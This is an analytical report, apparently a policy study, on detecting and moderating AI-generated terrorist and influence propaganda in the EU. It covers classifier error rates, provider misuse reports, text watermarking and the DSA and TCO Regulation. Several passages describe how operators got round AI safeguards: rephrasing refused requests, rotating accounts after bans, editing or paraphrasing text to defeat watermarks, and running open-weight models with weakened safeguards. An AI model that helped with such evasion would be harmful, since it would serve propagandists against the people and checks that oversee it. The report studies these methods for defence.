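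Results from live platforms are rarer than laboratory tests, because measuring recall means having people read a random sample of everything users post. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did this for the social network Bluesky. About 84 per cent of the posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful were harmful (its precision), but it had labelled only 22 per cent of the harmful posts in the random sample (its recall). Precision was 94 per cent for nudity, 67 per cent for intolerance and 51 per cent for rudeness. The study covers every type of harmful content and gives no separate recall rate for terrorist material, which platforms may pursue harder than rude remarks. But the precision figures suggest that moderation is least precise where decisions depend on interpretation, as decisions about the glorification of terrorism heavily do.

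### Rare content and false alarms

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that users upload ten million items to a platform in a day, and 1,000 of them are terrorist content. The classifier detects 95 per cent of the terrorist items and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

| | Terrorist | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |
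| Flagged | 950 | about 10,000 | about 10,950 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 9,989,000 | about 9,989,050 |

Fewer than one in eleven flagged items is terrorist content. If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would remove about 10,000 lawful or harmless items a day along with 950 terrorist ones. For half of the flagged items to be terrorist content, the classifier would need a false alarm rate below 0.01 per cent.

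The platform can avoid most of these errors by having people check the flags. At one minute per item, 10,950 items take about 183 hours, or a day's work for 23 moderators. A large company can afford that, but a small one may be tempted to rely on the software alone.

If generated propaganda raised the number of terrorist items to 100,000 of the ten million uploads, the same classifier would flag 95,000 of them, along with about 9,900 other items. More than 90 per cent of its flags would now be correct. But it would also miss 5,000 terrorist items instead of 50, and checking every flag would take almost 220 moderators. The company could argue that automatic deletion had become accurate enough, although it would remove about as many lawful posts a day as it would have before the increase.

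Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, give a real example of how few flagged texts may be extremist. They wanted to know how much extremist writing there was in Dolma, a public collection of English text for training language models, and screened a random sample of 200,000 documents. Each of four language models received definitions of extremism and decided which documents fitted them. GPT-4o mini then checked whatever the first model had flagged. When the models could apply any of three definitions, the results were:

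| First model | Documents flagged | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,262 | 280 | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 986 | 274 | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 526 | 241 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 | 390 | 217 | 56% |

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged. She judged ten of them extremist. Six were hate speech without any extremist narrative, four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and one argued against extremism. She could not judge another four, which came from political debates outside Europe and North America, without more context. Adding a second model therefore does not remove the need for a person who knows the subject.

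The results also varied by definition. Five of the ten texts flagged under the British government's definition were extremist, compared with three of ten and two of ten under definitions by two researchers, but samples this small can't establish which definition is best. Nikolaev and Mattheis also could not practically estimate how many extremist documents the models had missed, so they present their result as a minimum. None of the 30 texts was jihadist propaganda, so the test shows little about how well the models would recognise the content that European authorities refer most often.

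### YouTube and the war in Syria

False alarms affect some users more than others. In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced machine-learning software to find extremist videos. By August, YouTube had removed thousands of videos that documented the war in Syria, The New York Times reported that month. Some showed air strikes and their victims, and human rights groups had been collecting them as possible evidence of war crimes. YouTube acknowledged it sometimes made mistakes, and restored some of the material after complaints.

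A video of an explosion, a body or an armed man with a flag may come from a group that is proud of the attack or from a neighbour who wants the world to know about it. The footage can be almost the same, so a classifier trained on propaganda will give both videos high scores unless it also takes account of who posted them and why.

An average error rate doesn't show which users the errors affect. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of all uploads, most users will never notice, because they post holiday pictures and football clips. But a Syrian who films little except the war could lose many videos or a whole channel. Uploaders can appeal, but someone who filmed an air strike may since have been killed, or may have fled and lost access to the account.

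People interviewed by FRA similarly feared that the TCO Regulation could affect reporting and research on conflicts that involve terrorist groups or divide the public. Classifiers can apply the exemption for journalism and research only if they can identify the purpose of a post. If propaganda multiplied, companies would have a stronger reason to rely on automatic decisions, and the errors would probably affect witnesses to a war disproportionately.

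### More items do not necessarily reach more people

The calculations so far count items, but propaganda has no effect until someone sees it, and people don't have more attention to give when text becomes easier to produce. Suppose a channel has 5,000 subscribers who each look at 20 of its posts a day. It gets 100,000 views a day whether it publishes 20 posts or 20,000. At 20,000 posts, each subscriber would see a tiny part of the output, and many would probably mute the channel or leave.

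Accounts and reputations are also scarce, so removing accounts, as Twitter and Telegram did, should still work when every file is new. Saltman and Gilmour describe software that estimates whether two accounts have the same owner, which helps a platform recognise people it has already banned. This software can work even if the owner never posts the same thing twice.

By this argument, matching could also prevent a larger share of views than the 1 − 1/k formula gives for postings. Suppose that supporters post 100 popular videos 1,000 times each and 100,000 generated videos once each. That makes 200,000 postings of 100,100 variants, so matching can stop at most about half of the postings. But people tend to copy what others want to watch, so the popular videos probably account for much more than half of the views, and a company could still prevent most of the viewing.

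Recommendation systems are the weakest point in the argument that cheap production does not increase reach. On many platforms, software chooses what each person sees, so a video can find an audience even if its maker has no followers. The European Commission says that algorithmic amplification of extremist content furthers radicalisation. If a platform shows every new video to a few users and then promotes the ones that hold their attention, somebody who posts 1,000 different videos has more chances of success than somebody who posts ten, so cheap production would increase reach.

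The platform would still know which videos were attracting viewers. It could have a moderator check any video with a medium risk score before recommending it to more than, say, 500 people. If 1 per cent of 100,000 generated videos reached that threshold, moderators would have to watch 1,000 of them. The other 99,000 would stay online with small audiences. This would be a good result if the aim is to limit how many people see propaganda, even though an authority that measures success by the number of items removed would consider it poor.

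Personal messages don't need a large audience. If a recruiter uses a model to write to 200 people individually, each message has one reader, and k is 1 by design. Many of these messages would be sent in private chats, which the TCO Regulation doesn't cover, and total views would be a poor measure of the danger.

Researchers therefore need to measure whether machine-generated propaganda reaches more people than the conventional kind. Saltman and Gilmour call for research that compares terrorists' use of AI with similar activity that uses other tools. Platforms could contribute by reporting how many views each terrorist item received before its removal and whether they judged it to be machine-generated. If the number of items rose tenfold while total views stayed the same, the increase would burden moderators more than it helped propagandists.

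### European plans for AI-assisted detection

In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the European Commission promises to work with Europol on better AI-assisted detection of extremist content. It also wants shared threat indicators, and faster cooperation between platforms, police and researchers to identify AI-generated propaganda and coordinated radicalisation campaigns. The passage sets no date or accuracy target.

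Other parts of the agenda would support this work. The Commission plans to invite research proposals on early detection under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in 2026 and beyond, and wants to help police test and introduce the resulting tools. It will also issue guidelines on how police and courts can use certified AI systems for high-risk purposes. Europol is to strengthen its analysis of publicly available information and develop a special capability to monitor extremists on gaming platforms.

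Better detection would help most where people still search by hand, as the Dutch authority does. But it could overwhelm the officers who assess the results. In the example of ten million uploads, the classifier flagged about 10,950 items in one day, and fewer than one in eleven of those flags was correct. Authorities across the EU have referred fewer items than that in an average two months since 2023. Software that only produced longer lists would leave Europol's experts less time for each item.

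The software would be more useful for deciding what the experts see first, for example by putting fast-spreading material at the top. It could also use embeddings to group uploads with the same message, so an expert who had judged a few could deal with the rest much faster. This would save some of the work that matching saves when people post identical copies. Somebody would still have to check each group for news reports and other lawful uses, and a removal order would still need the exact address of every item.

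*Europol Coordinates Largest Action Against Audio-Based Terrorist Propaganda* (Riehle, 2026) describes audio as harder to moderate than pictures or video. Software can transcribe speech for a classifier, but a transcript leaves out the melody and tone that may identify a song as a group's anthem.

The Commission hopes that smarter tools will keep terrorist content from resurfacing after authorities have identified it. Europol's planned hash database is meant to do this, but it has the same 1 − 1/k limit as GIFCT's. Shared threat indicators could be more useful against new variants if they described accounts and campaigns as well as files. They would also be riskier for users than hashes, because a single wrong indicator could make someone lose all of their accounts.

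## How model providers detect and stop the production of propaganda

The Commission's detection plans mostly concern material that is already online. If someone used a commercial AI model to produce it, the model provider may have had a chance to act earlier. The provider sees the request, the user's earlier requests and the model's answer, often before anything is public, whereas a platform sees the finished item, the account that posted it and the size of its audience.

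Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic's investigators can sometimes watch an operation while its organisers are still choosing targets and writing material. Once the operation launches, they can no longer observe it directly and depend on public sources and data from other companies.

A model provider also cannot delete text that a user has copied out of a conversation, whereas a platform can remove a post from its own site. The provider therefore has to prevent the model from writing the text, or identify the user before they produce much more.

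### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a call for an attack. Providers also add separate checks, two of which Saltman and Gilmour describe. A prompt filter assesses a request before it reaches the model and can change it to make it harmless. Contextual guardrails also cover the user's previous requests, because a series of innocent questions can add up to a dangerous one. A provider can also run a classifier on the answer before the user sees it. To find gaps in these defences, companies use red teaming, in which specialists pose as terrorists or other malicious users.

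A refusal does not necessarily stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help with a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The posts OpenAI found had hardly any viewers.

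The user could still use ChatGPT after the refusal, and OpenAI learned a great deal about Chinese operations from the later progress reports. It is unclear whether OpenAI left the account open on purpose. Police face the same choice between having a propagandist's account deleted and continuing to watch it.

Many requests for propaganda look like ordinary office work. Anthropic found a user in Kenya who requested batches of exactly 50 posts, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user wanted the posts to sound like spontaneous comments, and used the same template to advertise shops. A filter strict enough to block such requests would also block a lot of marketing. Terrorist material poses a similar problem, since a journalist and a supporter may both ask for a translation of the same Islamic State speech. Users can also rephrase a request, and in several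 of Anthropic's cases Claude then produced part of what it had first refused.

### Investigating accounts

A provider can learn more by examining many requests together than by examining one alone. One person in Bangladesh ran a program that had Claude invent political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Any one story might have passed for fiction, but the repeated format and the user's own description of the output as "fake news" left little doubt about its purpose.

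This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Losing an account is a much smaller setback at a model provider than on a platform. When Telegram deletes a channel, the administrators lose their subscribers. A Claude account has no audience, so a banned user who has saved their instructions can open another account and carry on. A ban is therefore useful mainly if the provider can recognise the same user later. Anthropic built new detection around this operation's habits because it expected the people behind it to return.

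Each provider may also see only part of a propaganda operation. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the user probably took the descriptions to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute that used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting its website. The website's articles did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere. The promotional posts were a minor part of the operation, but they led OpenAI to the rest.

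### Seventy news sites and one Claude account

Anthropic's largest case by number of articles concerned LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operators used a single Claude account to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Each site had its own account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The political slant changed from place to place, which suggested to Anthropic that the agency was working for paying customers, though Anthropic could not confirm who they were.

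The operators had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real news reports. They sometimes slanted the same report in opposite political directions for different audiences. In every request, they specified the same machine-readable format, exact character limits and three or four internal links, so that software could publish the articles automatically. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists.

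Anthropic found the account during wider investigations into influence operations. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had also registered all the web addresses within a ten-week period and ran the sites on shared infrastructure. A common technical identifier connected the sites to one operator account.

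Flagging the articles one by one would have taken 8,913 notices, more than half the number of items the EU IRU judged fit for referral in all of 2023. Anthropic stopped Claude from producing more by banning the account and the organisation behind it. But the ban did not remove any articles already published. Anthropic depended on others to do that, so it released the shared identifier and a sample of the sites with their X accounts, and made the full list available separately.

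Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience, and most of the articles it identified did draw little visible response. But the ban came at least 11 weeks after the simultaneous articles of September 2025, and by then the operators had had time to publish thousands of articles. A small audience is also less reassuring when the publisher is a terrorist group, which might need only one of its texts to reach the right person.

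### Seven tweets from one prompt

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a case with much wider reach. The company banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users usually wrote their requests in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name.

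The main user also generated batches of short English comments. OpenAI's investigators searched for the exact wording online and found many of the comments on X and Telegram, posted by accounts with no declared link to Rybar. In one batch of seven tweets from a single request, they found six, each on a different X account:

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |
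| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per follower | about 0.25 | about 0.07 |

The same model wrote all seven tweets in response to the same request, yet one had more than 2,600 times as many views as another. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to the accounts' follower counts. This fits the evidence from Twitter and Telegram that an established audience is harder to replace than a text. If X had suspended the largest account, views would probably have fallen far more than if ChatGPT had refused to write one of the tweets.

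The same user asked for help with a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and OpenAI saw a budget of up to $600,000 for the most ambitious project. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched the plans. It also could not establish how the comments got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted them.

### How far the known operations reached

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from Category One (a single community on one platform) to Category Six. OpenAI put the Rybar network at the top of Category Three because its content had spread to many communities on several platforms. Anthropic put the French agency's sites in Category Two. Anthropic rated eight operations in total, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. A local radio station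 in the Central African Republic broadcast the Category Four operation's material every day.

These ratings do not measure how generated propaganda performs in general, because the companies publish only cases they have found, and Anthropic says it picked notable and novel ones. A single item can also spread widely without a large operation behind it. *Technology Evolves the Tactics* (Stevenson, 2025) describes an AI-generated image of men with knives outside the British Parliament that received about 900,000 views on X. An anti-Muslim account posted it less than three hours after the murders in Southport in July 2024.

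Most of the operations belonged to states, political movements or commercial firms. The closest to terrorist content as the EU defines it was an Iranian operation. Its user had Claude write messages in the official voice of a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guard, which is now on the EU's terrorist list. Small groups of jihadist or far-right supporters may be harder to find, because someone who makes ten videos a month leaves fewer traces than an agency with 70 websites.

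### Watermarks in text

If propaganda gets past a provider's checks, a mark in the output could help others recognise it later. Some companies add a visible label to pictures or hidden information to the image file. Stevenson gives Meta's "Imagined with AI" labels as an example. The hidden information is easy to lose, since a screenshot does not preserve it.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In a well-known 2023 method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the division and count the green tokens.

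Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. In a text of T tokens without a watermark, about T/2 will be green by chance. If G tokens are green, the number of standard deviations above that average is:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The examples below are hypothetical and assume that 70 per cent of the tokens in a watermarked text are green.

| Text | Tokens | Green | z | Chance of a score this high without a watermark |
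|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, unchanged | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |
| Article after heavy editing | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | 1 in 350 |
| Short post, unchanged | 30 | 21 | 2.2 | 1 in 47 |

The unchanged article is almost certainly watermarked, while the edited one, in which half of the tokens have lost the pattern, is only suspicious. The test is nearly useless on the short post alone, because if a platform checked ten million human-written posts of that length, more than 200,000 would score at least as high. The platform would do better to combine posts from the same account. Twenty such posts contain 600 tokens, and if 420 are green, z is 9.8.

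Google DeepMind tested its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated answers with and without the watermark about equally (Dathathri et al., 2024). But translating a text, or having another model rewrite it, replaces most of the tokens and can erase the watermark. Detecting the watermark also requires the provider's secret key, so a platform would need the cooperation of every provider whose text it wanted to recognise.

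A watermark shows which model wrote a text. The same pattern would be in homework, business letters and recipes from that model, so a platform would still need a classifier or a moderator to judge whether a text is propaganda.

### Looking a text up in the logs

A provider that stores its model's answers can search them for a suspect text. The simplest search is for exact wording. Software divides each answer into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores a hash of each run. A 200-word text has 193 such runs. Replacing one word alters at most eight of them, so at least 185 still match.

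This tolerance matters because propagandists make small edits. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site from which someone had removed ChatGPT's dashes, probably to hide the article's origin. After that edit, a hash of the whole article would no longer have matched the original's, but most of the sequences of words would still have matched.

If another model has rephrased the whole text, the provider can use embeddings to compare meanings instead of words. Krishna and colleagues tested such searches in 2023 with a database of 15 million generated texts. They found 80 to 97 per cent of the paraphrased texts, while wrongly matching 1 per cent of texts written by people. That error rate is acceptable for checking 50 suspicious posts, but not for screening a platform, where it would produce 100,000 false matches in ten million posts. A popular chatbot also writes far more than 15 million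 answers, and a larger database contains more texts that resemble a suspicious post by chance.

A provider can search its model's answers only while it still has them. Keeping them longer makes a search more likely to succeed, but it also means storing the private conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with propaganda. Storing only hashes would reduce the privacy risk, though the provider could then no longer search by meaning.

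A match can also point to the wrong person. If a researcher published a model's translation of a speech and a supporter of the speaker copied it, the log search would lead to the researcher. The provider would have to look at the account's other requests before deciding whether to ban it.

### What a useful flag would contain

The exact web address in a referral is of little use to a model provider, which has nothing to delete there. It needs information that connects the public material to one of its users:

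| Information in the flag | What the provider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Full texts, or the original image and video files | Search stored answers and test for a watermark |
| The time each item first appeared | Limit the search to the preceding hours or days |
| Names of posting accounts, websites and invented authors | Look for the same names in users' requests |
| Recurring slogans, hashtags and languages | Find accounts that keep giving the same instructions |
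| The reason the material is illegal or deceptive | Judge it against the provider's own rules |

Suppose Europol finds 60 differently worded texts in five languages that all praise the same attack on a railway station. It cannot tell which model wrote them, so it sends the texts and posting times to several providers. Most find no matches, but one finds that its model wrote 45 of the texts for a single account, along with 400 similar texts that nobody has posted yet. The provider bans the account and shares hashes of the 400 texts with platforms.

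If a model provider gave platforms the propaganda texts it had detected, the platforms could block exact or lightly edited copies the first time anyone tried to post them. This would improve on the present system, in which hash matching normally fails against variants that appear only once because the platforms have no earlier copy to match. However, the providers' reports mostly describe sharing websites, accounts and technical identifiers, not unpublished texts.

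A flag to a provider would also be more intrusive than a referral to a platform, because the provider would have to search private conversations, while the platform only checks a public post. A mistaken flag could lead a company to read a historian's or novelist's requests without that person knowing.

### What companies already share

Informal versions of such flags exist. OpenAI investigated a lead from Meta and found a ChatGPT user writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, an apparently fictitious academic. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, provided the tip about the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

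Anthropic identified the other seven operations through its own detection and investigations. Two of the nine cases therefore came from tips, a substantial share given that no formal referral system supplied them. In several cases Anthropic also passed indicators to platforms and researchers, and it reports sharing intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

GIFCT could provide a more regular channel. It says five of its members offered AI services at the end of 2025. Anthropic is a member, but OpenAI was not among the companies that joined in 2025. The French model developer Mistral AI has joined the EU Internet Forum, according to Goldstein Report's *EU Internet Forum welcomes new members to tackle harmful and illegal content*.

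GIFCT's hash database was designed for platforms, but a model provider could use it to check pictures and videos that users upload for editing. Saltman and Gilmour mention versions of the Christchurch footage with cartoon characters placed over the victims. If a user uploaded the original footage to an AI editing tool, the provider could recognise it and refuse to alter it. The database would not help with a new picture generated from a written description.

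There is still no equivalent of a shared hash for requests and answers. Saltman and Gilmour recommend that companies develop common categories for the ways violent groups use AI, partly so that small developers can adopt methods that larger ones have already tested. Common categories would also make flags easier to understand, because one company may call an account "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" while another treats the same activity as spam.

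### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

A 2026 dispute in Canada concerned when a provider should tell the police about a user. On 10 February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had detected her ChatGPT account while scanning for misuse, including use that might further violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

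About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. Some thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by SeekYourSounds. The company also argued that reporting too many people causes harm, for example when police turn up at a user's home.

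The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded OpenAI's ban with a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. The provincial government complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the account to provincial officials at a previously planned meeting the day after the shooting.

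OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. By late February OpenAI was saying it had changed its rules and would have sent the shooter's messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

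Writing a rule that would have caught a known attacker is easier than working out how many harmless people it would report. If a service had 500 million users and one in 100,000 wrote something similarly alarming each month, the police would receive 5,000 reports a month, nearly all of them about people who would never attack anyone. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its new rules by publishing how many users it reports and how often the police find a real threat. Saltman and Gilmour had called in 2025 for guidance on how AI companies should assess the causes of violence connected with a model's output when they report it.

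The case concerned a possible attacker, and a rule designed for possible attackers will miss most propagandists. Someone who generates 500 posts praising an old attack may pose no imminent danger. Providers would need a separate rule for when to tell Europol or a national authority about propaganda. They would probably also need a lower threshold for sharing the material than for naming the user.

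### Open-weight models

All of these measures depend on a company operating the model. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer receives no requests, keeps no logs and has no account to ban. The user can also disable a watermark or weaken the built-in safeguards. The developer can withdraw the files from its website, but not the copies that people already have. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which IISD summarises, finds that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

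Older or smaller models may be good enough to produce propaganda, as an early model was for DC Weekly. The Chinese user whose plan ChatGPT refused described operations that ran the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own equipment.

Many people still use commercial services to produce propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. They had to hide their location to use it, though Chinese open-weight models were available to them. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Convenience may be part of the reason, since running a large model requires suitable hardware and some technical knowledge.

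Some users rent access to an open-weight model from a company that runs it on its own servers. That company can keep logs, check requests and close accounts as OpenAI or Anthropic can, even if it did not develop the model, so authorities could send it the same kind of flag. They would have no provider to flag only when users run a model privately.

Stricter commercial services may push some users towards private models or smaller providers. Stevenson cites research on far-right users who moved to fringe services to create harmful material and then returned to mainstream platforms to spread it. Refusals by large providers did not stop them from making the material, but they still needed a site such as Reddit, Telegram or X to reach an audience.

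When propaganda comes from a privately run model, authorities and platforms can only use the methods they already use against distribution, from deleting items to seizing servers. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, but it still needed accounts on other companies' platforms, and those companies could suspend the accounts.

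## What EU law asks of model providers: the designation of ChatGPT

Model providers have adopted most of their measures against propaganda voluntarily, but EU law will soon require more of OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first generative AI service to come under the act's strictest rules. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risk that ChatGPT spreads illegal content. But the designation gives the police no way to flag a propagandist's account, and neither the TCO Regulation nor the AI Act clearly provides one.

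### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone has far more. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives an average of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the same months of 2026.

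The Commission took almost a year to answer the harder question of what kind of service ChatGPT is. In April 2026 a spokesman would say only that language models could fall under the DSA (Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026)).

Under the DSA, a service is a search engine if people can use it to look for information across more or less the whole web, whatever form the results take. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's short explanation that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the definition. Lorente and Gardhouse had made a similar argument in February, but they would also count answers that the model gives from its training data, because these meet the same need for information.

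The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Platforms have a "safe harbour": they are generally not liable for what users upload until they learn it is illegal. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that treating a chatbot as a platform could imply that its answers are other people's content, although the company's own model generates them.

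The result might have been different for a chatbot inside a social network. A Commission source gave the example of Grok, X's chatbot, in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission was already investigating Grok by then because X is a designated platform.

### The duties and their dates

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts it at the end of December 2026. OpenAI must then:

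- assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including the spread of illegal content and threats to public security;
- carry out a further assessment before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks;
- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give approved researchers access to data.

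The Commission supervises OpenAI together with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland. The Commission can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

These duties work better than removal orders against propaganda with many variants. If OpenAI improves a filter after a risk assessment, the filter applies to every later request, and nobody has to find each text first. The assessments could also become frequent. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that AI services change much faster than established platforms, and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. But the duties concern the service as a whole, so OpenAI could meet all of them and still overlook an account that produces propaganda.

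It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT these obligations cover. The Commission had not yet published its decision when Tobias Mast, a media law researcher, commented on it in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). Mast considers the classification reasonable, but notes that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, so some of its rules fit chatbots badly. According to The Next Web, the DSA should cover a request for the names of local election candidates, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. By the same logic, it would cover a request to find Islamic State's latest statement, but perhaps not a request to write a new one in the same style.

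Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function could be included as a "related system", which a designated company must assess along with its service. The Commission can also investigate such systems. If the Commission accepts this argument, OpenAI will have to assess how people use ChatGPT to write propaganda. Otherwise, the assessment may cover little more than how people use it to find existing propaganda.

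Enforcement is likely to be slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. At that pace, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

Researchers may learn something sooner by asking OpenAI how many accounts it bans for terrorist propaganda and how much those accounts had produced. The answers would help fill the gap in Europol's statistics. But the procedure for requesting data has had a weak start. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that researchers withdrew six of them.

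### Notices under the DSA

The DSA has its own rules for flagging illegal content, but they depend on the type of service:

| Rule | Services it binds | Does it reach ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Act on notices of illegal content (Article 16) | Hosting services | For material it stores for users; otherwise disputed |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Online platforms | Only for functions that publish users' material |
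| Report back on authorities' orders (Article 9) | All online intermediaries | Yes, but another law must provide the power to issue the order |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Designated platforms and search engines | Yes |

Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about whether a search engine is a hosting service. They argue that it is, because it stores users' queries to improve and personalise the results. They also point out that lawmakers rejected a proposal to give search engines their own category.

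Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right, a notice would be of limited use against propaganda. Article 16 lets someone report a stored item so that the company can remove it. Removing a stored query would help the police little if the user had already copied the answer and posted it elsewhere.

The DSA's preamble lists the internet referral units of Europol and national police forces as examples of bodies that could become trusted flaggers. But only online platforms have to give trusted flaggers' notices priority, so the designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not extend that duty to it.

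OpenAI accepts more than the designation requires. It has a form for reporting illegal content and a portal where governments can request removals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also lists trusted flaggers among the senders of the notices it counts. The report covers ChatGPT, the video generator Sora 1 and a public catalogue of user-customised chatbots. It records no orders from member states' authorities in 2025, when they were sending other companies about 70 removal orders a month under the TCO Regulation.

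### Three situations under the TCO Regulation

A removal order can go only to a hosting provider, which the TCO Regulation defines as a company that stores information provided by a user, at that user's request. The regulation applies only if the company also makes the information available to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. The EU adopted the regulation more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and its definitions do not mention text that a company's own software generates.

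Suppose a supporter of Islamic State asks a chatbot for a speech praising an attack on a railway station. As long as the speech stays in a private chat, no authority can order its removal, even if the user generates 500 versions. The company may store the conversation, but only the user can read it.

Now suppose the user creates a link that lets anyone open the conversation, and posts it in a public Telegram channel. The speech is then available to the public at the user's request, and the authority can use the link as the exact address in its order. By publishing the conversation, the user has arguably provided the speech, even though the model wrote it. Under the regulation, the question is who provided the information, and someone who uploads an official Islamic State video has provided it without having made it. The company could still object that the user provided only the request, but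 this seems weak.

A removal order would make OpenAI delete the shared page, but the user could keep the speech and create another link from the same account. After repeated orders, the Irish regulator could declare OpenAI exposed to terrorist content and require it to take specific measures. But those measures only have to prevent terrorist content from reaching the public, so OpenAI could check conversations only when users share them.

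In the third situation, a company runs a video generator with a public feed, and the user posts a generated video of the speech there. The feed works like any other video platform, so removal orders should apply to it. Under the DSA, it would probably also count as an online platform that has to prioritize notices from trusted flaggers.

| | Private chat | Public link to a chat | Public video feed |
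|---|---|---|---|
| Available to the public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provided by the user | The request, at least | Probably | Probably |
| Removal order possible | No | Probably | Very probably |
| Effect of an order | – | Removes the page | Removes the video |

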